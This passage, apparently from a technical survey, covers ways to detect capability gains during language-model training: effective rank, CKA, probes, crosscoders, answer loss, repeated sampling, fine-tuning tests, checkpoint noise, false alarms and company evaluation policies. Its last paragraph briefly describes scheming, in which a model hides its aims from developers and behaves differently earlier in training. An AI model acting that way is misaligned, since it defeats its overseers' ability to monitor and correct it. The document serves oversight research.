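Memorization can have the same effect. If 1,000 inputs belong to 10 classes, a network that gives every input its own direction can produce representations with an effective rank of nearly 1,000, while one that gives all members of a class the same vector produces representations with a rank of at most 9 after the mean is subtracted. Replacing memorized answers with a general rule could therefore lower the rank even as the network improves.

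Effective rank can also fall because a few dimensions become dominant. For example, 100 directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 100. If the activations along one of them grow tenfold, its variance grows a hundredfold and the effective rank falls to about 20, though the other 99 directions still carry the same information. A simple check is the largest direction's share of the total variance, which here jumps from 1 to 50 percent. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks this share alongside effective rank.

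The dominant directions may matter little for a task. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from Pythia-1B's representations, its SciQ accuracy barely changed, going from 83.8 to 84.9 percent. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They conclude that researchers should use measures of the whole spectrum. Effective rank is one such measure, but it still depends heavily on the largest directions. If the decay exponent is 2, the top ten of 1,000 directions hold 94 percent of the variance, so changes in those ten could change the rank greatly while hardly affecting the model's answers.

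Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy loss. The model first learned to separate the common classes, and its effective rank rose as it grew more confident about them. It then began to separate the rare classes. Because it had fewer dimensions than classes, it encoded much of the new information along directions that were already dominant, and its effective rank fell even as it learned to make more distinctions. The rank did not fall this way when all classes were equally common, when the model had enough dimensions, or when the researchers used squared loss. Uneven word frequencies and a narrow representation could therefore produce the same pattern in a language model without any particular ability causing it.

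Training settings can also affect the rank. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. They mainly measured the effective rank of the output layer's weight matrix. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised it without consistently lowering the loss. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 nats, the effective rank ranged from about 40 to 80 percent of its maximum.

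The same study tested an earlier claim that a collapse in this rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose near the end of the run as the rank dropped sharply. A similar OLMo-style model trained under the same conditions showed neither change. When the researchers trained it on less data with smaller batches, its rank became much lower, but its loss still did not rise. Low rank alone therefore does not explain the deterioration.

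These results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, who measured activations within single runs. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the rank of the final-layer activations did not reliably predict performance either, and that it varied much less between models than the rank of the output weights. They recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings, and using them alongside tests of task performance.

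Kumar's alignment score for small networks avoids some of this ambiguity by comparing the network's most important input directions with the correct ones. Effective rank doesn't use a correct answer for comparison, so it is easy to compute for any model but hard to interpret.

### Rank changes before new abilities

If a change in rank reliably came before a new ability, developers could use it as a warning even without knowing what it meant. Billa tested this in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, with three levels of difficulty. At every checkpoint, Billa computed the effective rank of the last layer's activations on 200 examples of each task. Billa counted a task as acquired once the model's accuracy on it stayed at 50 percent or more for three checkpoints in a row.

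On every task, the effective rank dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the lowest point always came before the model learned the task, so Billa describes effective rank as a reliable precursor for hard tasks. It gave no advance signal on easy tasks, because the models learned them during the drop.

This ordering is weaker evidence than a success rate of 100 percent suggests. The rank dropped at about the same time for all tasks, and Billa's hard tasks are the ones that take thousands of steps to learn, so the drop was almost certain to come first every time. The rank also collapsed for multiplication in the smallest model, which never reached 50 percent accuracy at the hardest level. The evidence would be stronger if tasks whose rank recovered earlier were also learned earlier. Billa acknowledges that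 the measure doesn't show the order in which a model will learn tasks.

The study's probes provide better evidence that progress was hidden. At each checkpoint, Billa fitted a new probe to the last layer's activations, and it could find the correct token before the model could perform the task. However, each probe had to handle only one task, while the model's output layer had to handle all eight. Each probe's test set was also small, with about 40 examples (20% of 200).

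Billa reports a similar gap in Pythia-2.8B. On a set of logical deduction problems, the rank changed about 49,000 steps (roughly a third of the run) before the model acquired the ability. Easier benchmarks showed no gap. But the deduction set has only 26 problems, so the standard error is about 10 percentage points near 50 percent accuracy, and the effective rank of the 26 vectors can't exceed 26. One task of this size is not enough to establish that rank gives early warning in language models.

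Billa also estimated the local learning coefficient in the smallest transformer. It changed at the same time as the model's performance, not before.

### Similarity between two checkpoints

Two checkpoints can have the same effective rank and completely different representations, so researchers also compare them directly. A common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y contain the two checkpoints' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. Then

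CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. It is 0 if no activation in one set is correlated with any activation in the other.

Ignoring rotations is useful because a network can store the same information along different directions. If a feature moves from the first coordinate to the second, vectors such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each new vector has a cosine similarity of zero with the old one, but the CKA between the two sets is still 1.

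However, CKA can miss a new feature for much the same reason that the average loss can miss a rare skill. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. If training replaces the smaller one with an entirely new feature and leaves the larger one unchanged, CKA between the checkpoints is 0.9999. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes, CKA doesn't identify which features two representations share. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) applies CKA to 14 language models and describes models with similar representations but different reasoning.

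Researchers can also compare layers within a checkpoint. *Logic Before Language* found high CKA between many pairs of layers early in training. Later the layers formed distinct groups, which suggests that they had taken on different roles.

Similarity measures can show that a model's representations are still changing after a test score levels off. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked the middle-layer activations of three language models with about 1 billion parameters each. OLMo-1B's accuracy at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects had mostly leveled off by 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion. The researchers used cosine similarity, so part of this change could have been rotation rather than new information.

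### Probes that date a feature

Researchers who already have a feature in mind can use probes to show what has changed. They fit a probe for the feature at every checkpoint and note when it begins to succeed. These probes need the same controls as probes for the carry digit in addition problems, including a comparison with random weights.

Researchers began by probing checkpoints of language models that fill in missing words. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) did this for ALBERT and found that grammatical and semantic information became readable over about the same period. The score for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom, peaked at about step 150,000 and then declined slightly. *Probing Across Time* (2021) extended the method to a wider range of knowledge in RoBERTa, a related model.

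*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) found a clearer order in RoBERTa. Probes for parts of speech and sentence structure came close to their best scores within 30 to 60 epochs, while those for semantic roles and names kept improving. The contrast with ALBERT shows that the order can depend on the model and the probes. As with the quiet features, the decline in ALBERT's score need not mean the model lost information.

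*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) provides a clearer case of structure appearing before the corresponding ability. The study gave OLMo-2 checkpoints a text containing several facts about people and then asked about one of them. After 17 billion training tokens, the model named the right answer 24.9 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. But a pattern based on the order of the facts in the text already explained 29 percent of the variance in the relevant representations. The model seems to have begun organizing questions by where the fact appears in the text before it could retrieve the answer.

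Naidu and colleagues similarly found that the carry was readable before their models could add. In both cases, it is unclear whether the final model relies on the early structure. Checkpoints at 839 billion and 1.7 trillion tokens showed all three stages the study looked for, but only in scattered layers. The stages formed a continuous sequence across layers only in the released model.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

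Sparse autoencoders break each activation vector into a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret these features afterward by reading the text that activates them, whereas a probe requires them to choose a feature in advance. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to identify when particular concepts appear during training. But if each checkpoint has its own dictionary, feature 500 in one may not correspond to feature 500 in the next.

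A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for many checkpoints. Let a(t) be the activation vector at checkpoint t for some piece of text. The crosscoder computes a shared list of feature strengths,

f = g(Σ E(t)·a(t) + b), with the sum over all checkpoints,

and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

a(t) ≈ D(t)·f + c(t).

E(t) and D(t) are learned matrices, b and c(t) are constants, and g sets most feature strengths to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error and a penalty on the product of each feature's strength and the length of its column in D(t). If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column at that checkpoint towards zero, so the column's length, called the decoder norm, indicates when the feature is present. For example, relative norms of 0.01, 0.6 and 1 at three checkpoints would suggest that the feature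 is absent at the first, forming at the second and fully present at the third.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each. Some features already existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 but reached full strength at very different times. Many then persisted through more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, which can be present in at most 21 of the 32 checkpoints because the researchers sampled early training densely.

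Features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and kept rotating slowly afterwards. If OLMo-1B's features also keep rotating, this could explain some of the late change in cosine similarity that Bayazit and colleagues measured.

More complex features tended to appear later, but the relationship was weak. Across 100 features that another language model rated for complexity, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was 0.31, so complexity accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in timing.

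When a phrase such as "Marie Curie" recurs, a model can predict "Curie" after "Marie" by finding an earlier token that came right after "Marie". In Pythia-6.9B, features that detect the previous token emerged at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while the induction features that recognize such repetitions emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The later features plausibly depend on the earlier ones, so this order is better evidence that one feature is a prerequisite for another than a change in effective rank would be.

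The estimates of when features form are still approximate. After step 47,000, the checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that appears to form gradually in that range could have formed quickly. The penalty may also suppress a feature while it is weak, making it seem to appear later than a probe would indicate.

Sharing a dictionary seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Ge and colleagues found that crosscoders reconstructed the activations about as well as separate dictionaries did. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied a similar method to the output layers of Pythia and OLMo-2, and its shared dictionaries explained 81 to 92 percent of the variance. On Pythia-160M, a shared dictionary stayed within 10 percentage points of separate dictionaries at every checkpoint while using far fewer features at a time.

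### Features that affect the answers

To find out which features the model uses, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each crosscoder feature affects subject-verb agreement. They measured the model's preference for the correct verb as its log-probability minus that of the wrong verb. They used gradients to approximate how much this preference would change if they set the feature to zero. Dividing the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints shows when the feature mattered most.

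Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50 percent at 128 million tokens to over 90 percent at 4 billion. It then stayed stable until 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion, one feature responded to plural nouns for people. A detector for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had 18 percent of its total effect at 4 billion tokens and 82 percent at 286 billion. Other features mattered at 4 billion but hardly at all at 286 billion.

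This shows that a model can change how it performs a task while its score stays level, but it is not evidence of a hidden capability gain on that task. The model may only have become more confident in its answers. The language-modeling loss also normally keeps falling over such a long stretch of training. The new features may have developed because they help with other predictions, and may benefit agreement only incidentally.

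The shares use absolute values, so a feature that harms the answers can have the same share as one that helps. They are also relative, so a feature with tiny effects at every checkpoint could look important at one of them, although the researchers partly prevented this by setting a minimum effect. The researchers interpreted the features by hand and acknowledge that this was partly subjective.

Crosscoders also lose some of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions usually raised the model's cross-entropy by less than 0.2 nats, or by about 0.35 nats when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Although these increases are small next to the loss of an untrained model, they are large compared with the gains that a plateau can hide, so the dictionary could be missing the features responsible for a subtle improvement.

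Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The compute required grows with the number of checkpoints, so developers would need a signal that takes less compute, such as a change in similarity, to decide which checkpoints to compare.

Both crosscoder studies estimate how features affect predictions at a given checkpoint, but showing that a feature led to a later gain would require changing the training, as Gopalani and Hu did when they strengthened or weakened attention during a plateau. Researchers could suppress the previous-token features from step 1,000 and check whether the induction features and the ability to continue repeated sequences appear later than usual.

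## Watching for capability gains in a large training run

Probes and crosscoders can show when a feature formed, but the developer of a large model rarely knows in advance which feature will matter. Developers can more easily name important tasks, such as repairing software or solving math problems, and test checkpoints on them directly. These tests require questions with known answers, but no theory of how the model produces them. Because accuracy can stay near zero until an ability is well developed, developers can add three tests that are more sensitive: the loss on correct answers, repeated sampling and brief fine-tuning.

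### The loss on correct answers

For a question with a known answer, a developer can compute the loss on the tokens of the answer alone. Researchers often express it in bits per byte:

BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(answer token | question and earlier answer tokens),

where B is the length of the answer in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes the result comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

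This loss can fall long before accuracy rises, because the correct answer can become much more probable while a wrong one still ranks first.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared BPB with the usual scores on 30 benchmarks. They define signal as the largest difference in score between any two models in a group, and noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a run, both divided by the mean score. For models with 1 billion parameters, switching to BPB raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (math problems) and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (short programming problems). The signal here is a difference between models trained on different data, so the ratio is only indirect evidence that BPB would reveal progress within one run.

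Part of a fall in BPB may come from learning how answers are worded, so it helps to compare the loss on the correct answer with the loss on a similar but wrong one. If the losses on "The total is 42" and "The total is 47" fall equally, the model has learned the wording of the answer but not how to calculate the total.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested Pythia-160M on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary" rather than "John". Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 to 2.68, but accuracy on this task dipped to 31.7 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. At the low point, the correct name had a mean probability of 1.2 percent and the wrong one 2.4 percent. Both are hundreds of times higher than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, so the loss on the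 correct name had probably improved greatly since the start of training, even though the model now usually gave the wrong name a higher probability.

Tasks with many steps need a different approach. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which repair software by reading files, editing them and running tests. A base model, which has had only pretraining, usually can't issue well-formed commands and almost never completes such a task. Yu and colleagues therefore recorded successful attempts by finished models and reran the tests after every code change to find the "decisive step", the first change that makes the tests pass. They then measured each base model's BPB on the recorded action at that step, given everything that came before it.

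Across ten published base models, the ranking by this loss had a correlation of 0.964 with the ranking of their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The correlation was 0.915 for BPB averaged over all steps and −0.394 for scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. But the ten models differ greatly in size, which probably affects both rankings, so the result doesn't show that the loss could detect a small gain between checkpoints of one run. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models in the same way, the loss again ranked them correctly, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

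### Repeated sampling

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail a single test. Developers can find such rare successes by sampling many answers to each problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 on each of 500 problems. With one attempt per problem, the model averages 0.05 successes before the rise and 0.5 after, so both scores will probably be zero. With 1,000 attempts per problem, it solves about 10 percent of the problems at least once before the rise and 63 percent after.

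*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k from N attempts with C successes. It is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

With one success in ten attempts, half of the groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 percent.

If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling until the model has succeeded a fixed number of times, usually once or twice. This can measure very low rates, but at a rate of 1 in 100,000, each success takes 100,000 attempts on average, and an estimate based on one success is rough.

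Repeated sampling also requires answers that can be checked automatically and are hard to guess. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random has a 99 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

For coding agents, even a very large number of complete attempts may produce no successes, because the base model gets the commands wrong. Yu and colleagues started each model just before the decisive step of a recorded attempt and sampled up to 32 continuations. The base model of Qwen-3.5-35B solved 46.9 percent of one set of tasks this way, so it can often finish a repair. But the recorded attempt had already found the relevant files and perhaps the cause of the fault, and we can't tell from this test whether the model could have found them itself.

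### Brief fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a copy of a checkpoint on a task can bring out an ability that prompting does not. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to predict when later models would improve. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions, CommonsenseQA and CoLA's grammar judgments. With a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did little or no better than chance, while the larger models eventually improved.

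The researchers described accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some level E, and rising in a straight line after that:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

Fine-tuning moved E to a higher loss, so weaker models began to improve, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. For D fine-tuning examples, Snell and colleagues modeled the shift as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

They fitted this curve to the smallest model's checkpoints, using many amounts of fine-tuning data. Then they extended it down to the handful of examples in a prompt, to predict the loss at which models would begin to improve without fine-tuning. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the observed value.

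The researchers repeated the fit without the later checkpoints to see how early the method works. The first model that improved on MMLU had used 4.3 times as much compute as the most advanced checkpoint needed to predict the improvement. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. For GSM8K, one prediction failed even though predictions from both more and fewer checkpoints succeeded.

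A prediction could fall within the 0.1-nat tolerance and still misjudge the necessary training by more than a factor of two. Late in OLMo 7B's training, each doubling of training steps lowered the loss by about 3.6 percent. At that rate, lowering a loss of 2 nats by 0.1 nats takes about 2.6 times as many steps. Snell and colleagues also chose tasks on which larger models were known to improve, so the experiment can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. They predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve the APPS programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but could not check this because the largest released model has 70 billion.

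It is unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. Part of the gain from fine-tuning can also be trivial. For example, a model can score 2.6 percent on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training set. Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint on the same examples and comparing the results helps control for both problems.

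Other studies have tested the broader idea with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to its checkpoints. RL raised the 4-billion-token checkpoint's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some random seeds, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an ability is out of reach. The published scores exclude those failed runs.

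Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so repeated sampling may help developers decide which checkpoints to train further. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* warns that pass@k is not an upper limit on what training can achieve, and Bansal and colleagues found that applying RL directly to checkpoints also raised pass@32.

The kind of fine-tuning used in a test also matters. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examines cases where a high score after fine-tuning on worked solutions is a misleading guide to results after later RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes evidence that the higher-scoring checkpoint can become the weaker model after identical RL. A test should therefore resemble the training the finished model will receive.

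### How much scores vary between checkpoints

Benchmark scores fluctuate between neighboring checkpoints even when the model's abilities have not changed. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a 1.7-point range over its last 30 checkpoints.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) reports larger swings in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Japanese, English and code. The table gives the standard deviation of the model's scores over the last fifth of its checkpoints. The other two columns show how large a difference must be to exceed what noise alone would produce 95 percent of the time, assuming the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next.

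| Type of task | Standard deviation (points) | Change needed between two checkpoints | Change needed between two averages of five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.9 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Entity linking | 2.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Exam questions | 2.1 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Question answering | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Math | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

These thresholds are approximate. A real upward trend would inflate the standard deviation, and similar errors at neighboring checkpoints would make averaging less effective. Nishida and colleagues compared seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between size and fluctuation. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints reduced the fluctuation in most categories.

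A benchmark also has a limited number of questions, and a model might score higher or lower on another set of equal difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the size of this effect for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. If two models score about 50 percent and each answers every problem once, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing their answers problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

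Comparing two checkpoints question by question can detect a gain that comparing their total scores would miss. Suppose both answer the same 500 questions, and the later one corrects 27 of the earlier one's wrong answers but gets 13 questions wrong that the earlier one got right. The net gain is 14 questions, or 2.8 points. If each of the 40 changes were equally likely to be an improvement or a loss, the net change would have a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 questions. The gain is 2.2 times as large, which is significant at the 5 percent level. With accuracy near 50 percent, comparing only the totals would give a standard error of 3.2 points, too large for the same gain to be significant.

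Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as expected from the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points. A developer who compares two checkpoints by fine-tuning should therefore use several seeds for each.

### False alarms

The thresholds above apply to a single score. A developer who doesn't know what to look for will track many, and some will cross their thresholds by chance. With 200 signals, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, every check produces an average of

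200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms.

If the signals are independent, 87 percent of checks have at least one false alarm. If the signals tend to move together, for instance after a change in the learning rate, the average is still two false alarms per check, but they come in bursts.

Over 100 checks, this adds up to about 200 false alarms. If ten real gains occur in that period and the signals detect eight of them, only about 4 percent of all alarms are real, and staff may soon stop investigating them.

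Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real gains. To keep the chance of any false alarm at a check to 1 percent, each signal's false-alarm rate must be 0.005 percent. The multiple-choice score in the table would then have to rise by about 16 points between two checkpoints, instead of 9.5, to be flagged.

It is usually better to follow up each alarm with a second test on new questions. If the second test also has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the average number of false alarms per check falls from two to 0.02. The developer could compute answer losses at every checkpoint and reserve repeated sampling, fine-tuning and short decay runs for the few tasks that raise an alarm. Retesting the same questions at the next checkpoint gives weaker evidence, because if the earlier checkpoint used for comparison had an unusually low score,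 every later checkpoint will seem to have improved.

This arithmetic assumes that developers know each signal's false-alarm rate. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to measure such rates in small transformers that learn to continue repeated sequences. In 30 networks that differed only in their random seeds, attention to the previous token appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability did, or about 15 percent of the training time. The times at which the two appeared had a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

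Howe also trained networks that could not acquire the ability. In ten runs on text without repetition, previous-token attention never formed and there were no false alarms. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the previous token was useful for other predictions. The same signal raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early improvement in copying at the same check.

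The result shows that a signal can be reliable on one kind of data and useless on another. The improved rule's reliability is also less certain than Howe suggests, because zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a false alarm, which is impractical for large models.

Smaller pilot runs can't be used to predict exactly when an ability will appear in a large run either. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the same ability appeared at different times in models with different random seeds, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. None of the studies in this section measured how many real gains a monitoring system would miss, or how many false alarms it would raise, during the training of a frontier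 model.

### Rules for testing during training

AI companies' safety policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ in what triggers a test or a safeguard.

In an earlier version of its policy, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models each time effective compute doubled during training. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. If the methods stay the same, half of a run's compute can fall between the last two evaluations. Snell and colleagues' leads of 1.9 to 4.3 times in compute are about one to two doublings, so a fine-tuning test on this schedule would warn of a capability gain one or two evaluations ahead at best.

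A later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This rule protects against a capability gain mid-run only if the tests detect the gain in time.

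Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarizes the sequence as "lighter-touch" evaluations at appropriate trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. Automatically measuring answer losses could serve as a lighter-touch evaluation, and developers could follow up suspicious changes with sampling or fine-tuning.

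None of the provisions described here uses a loss level or a measurement of the network's internal activations as a trigger. Developers may still use such signals internally. Some also publish results from unfinished runs. NVIDIA, for example, tracked Nemotron 3 Super with checkpoint averages, but the results it published were scores on general benchmarks.

Test results and incidents can affect training. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work on its Astra models because it had determined the models might have a critical level of cyber capability. It paused many training and evaluation workloads until they met the new standard. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations.

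Scheduled tests can also miss problems that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures before restoring limited access.

*We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that outside experts should examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. A model that behaves well on the final tests may have behaved differently earlier in training, and detecting this requires access to the earlier checkpoints.
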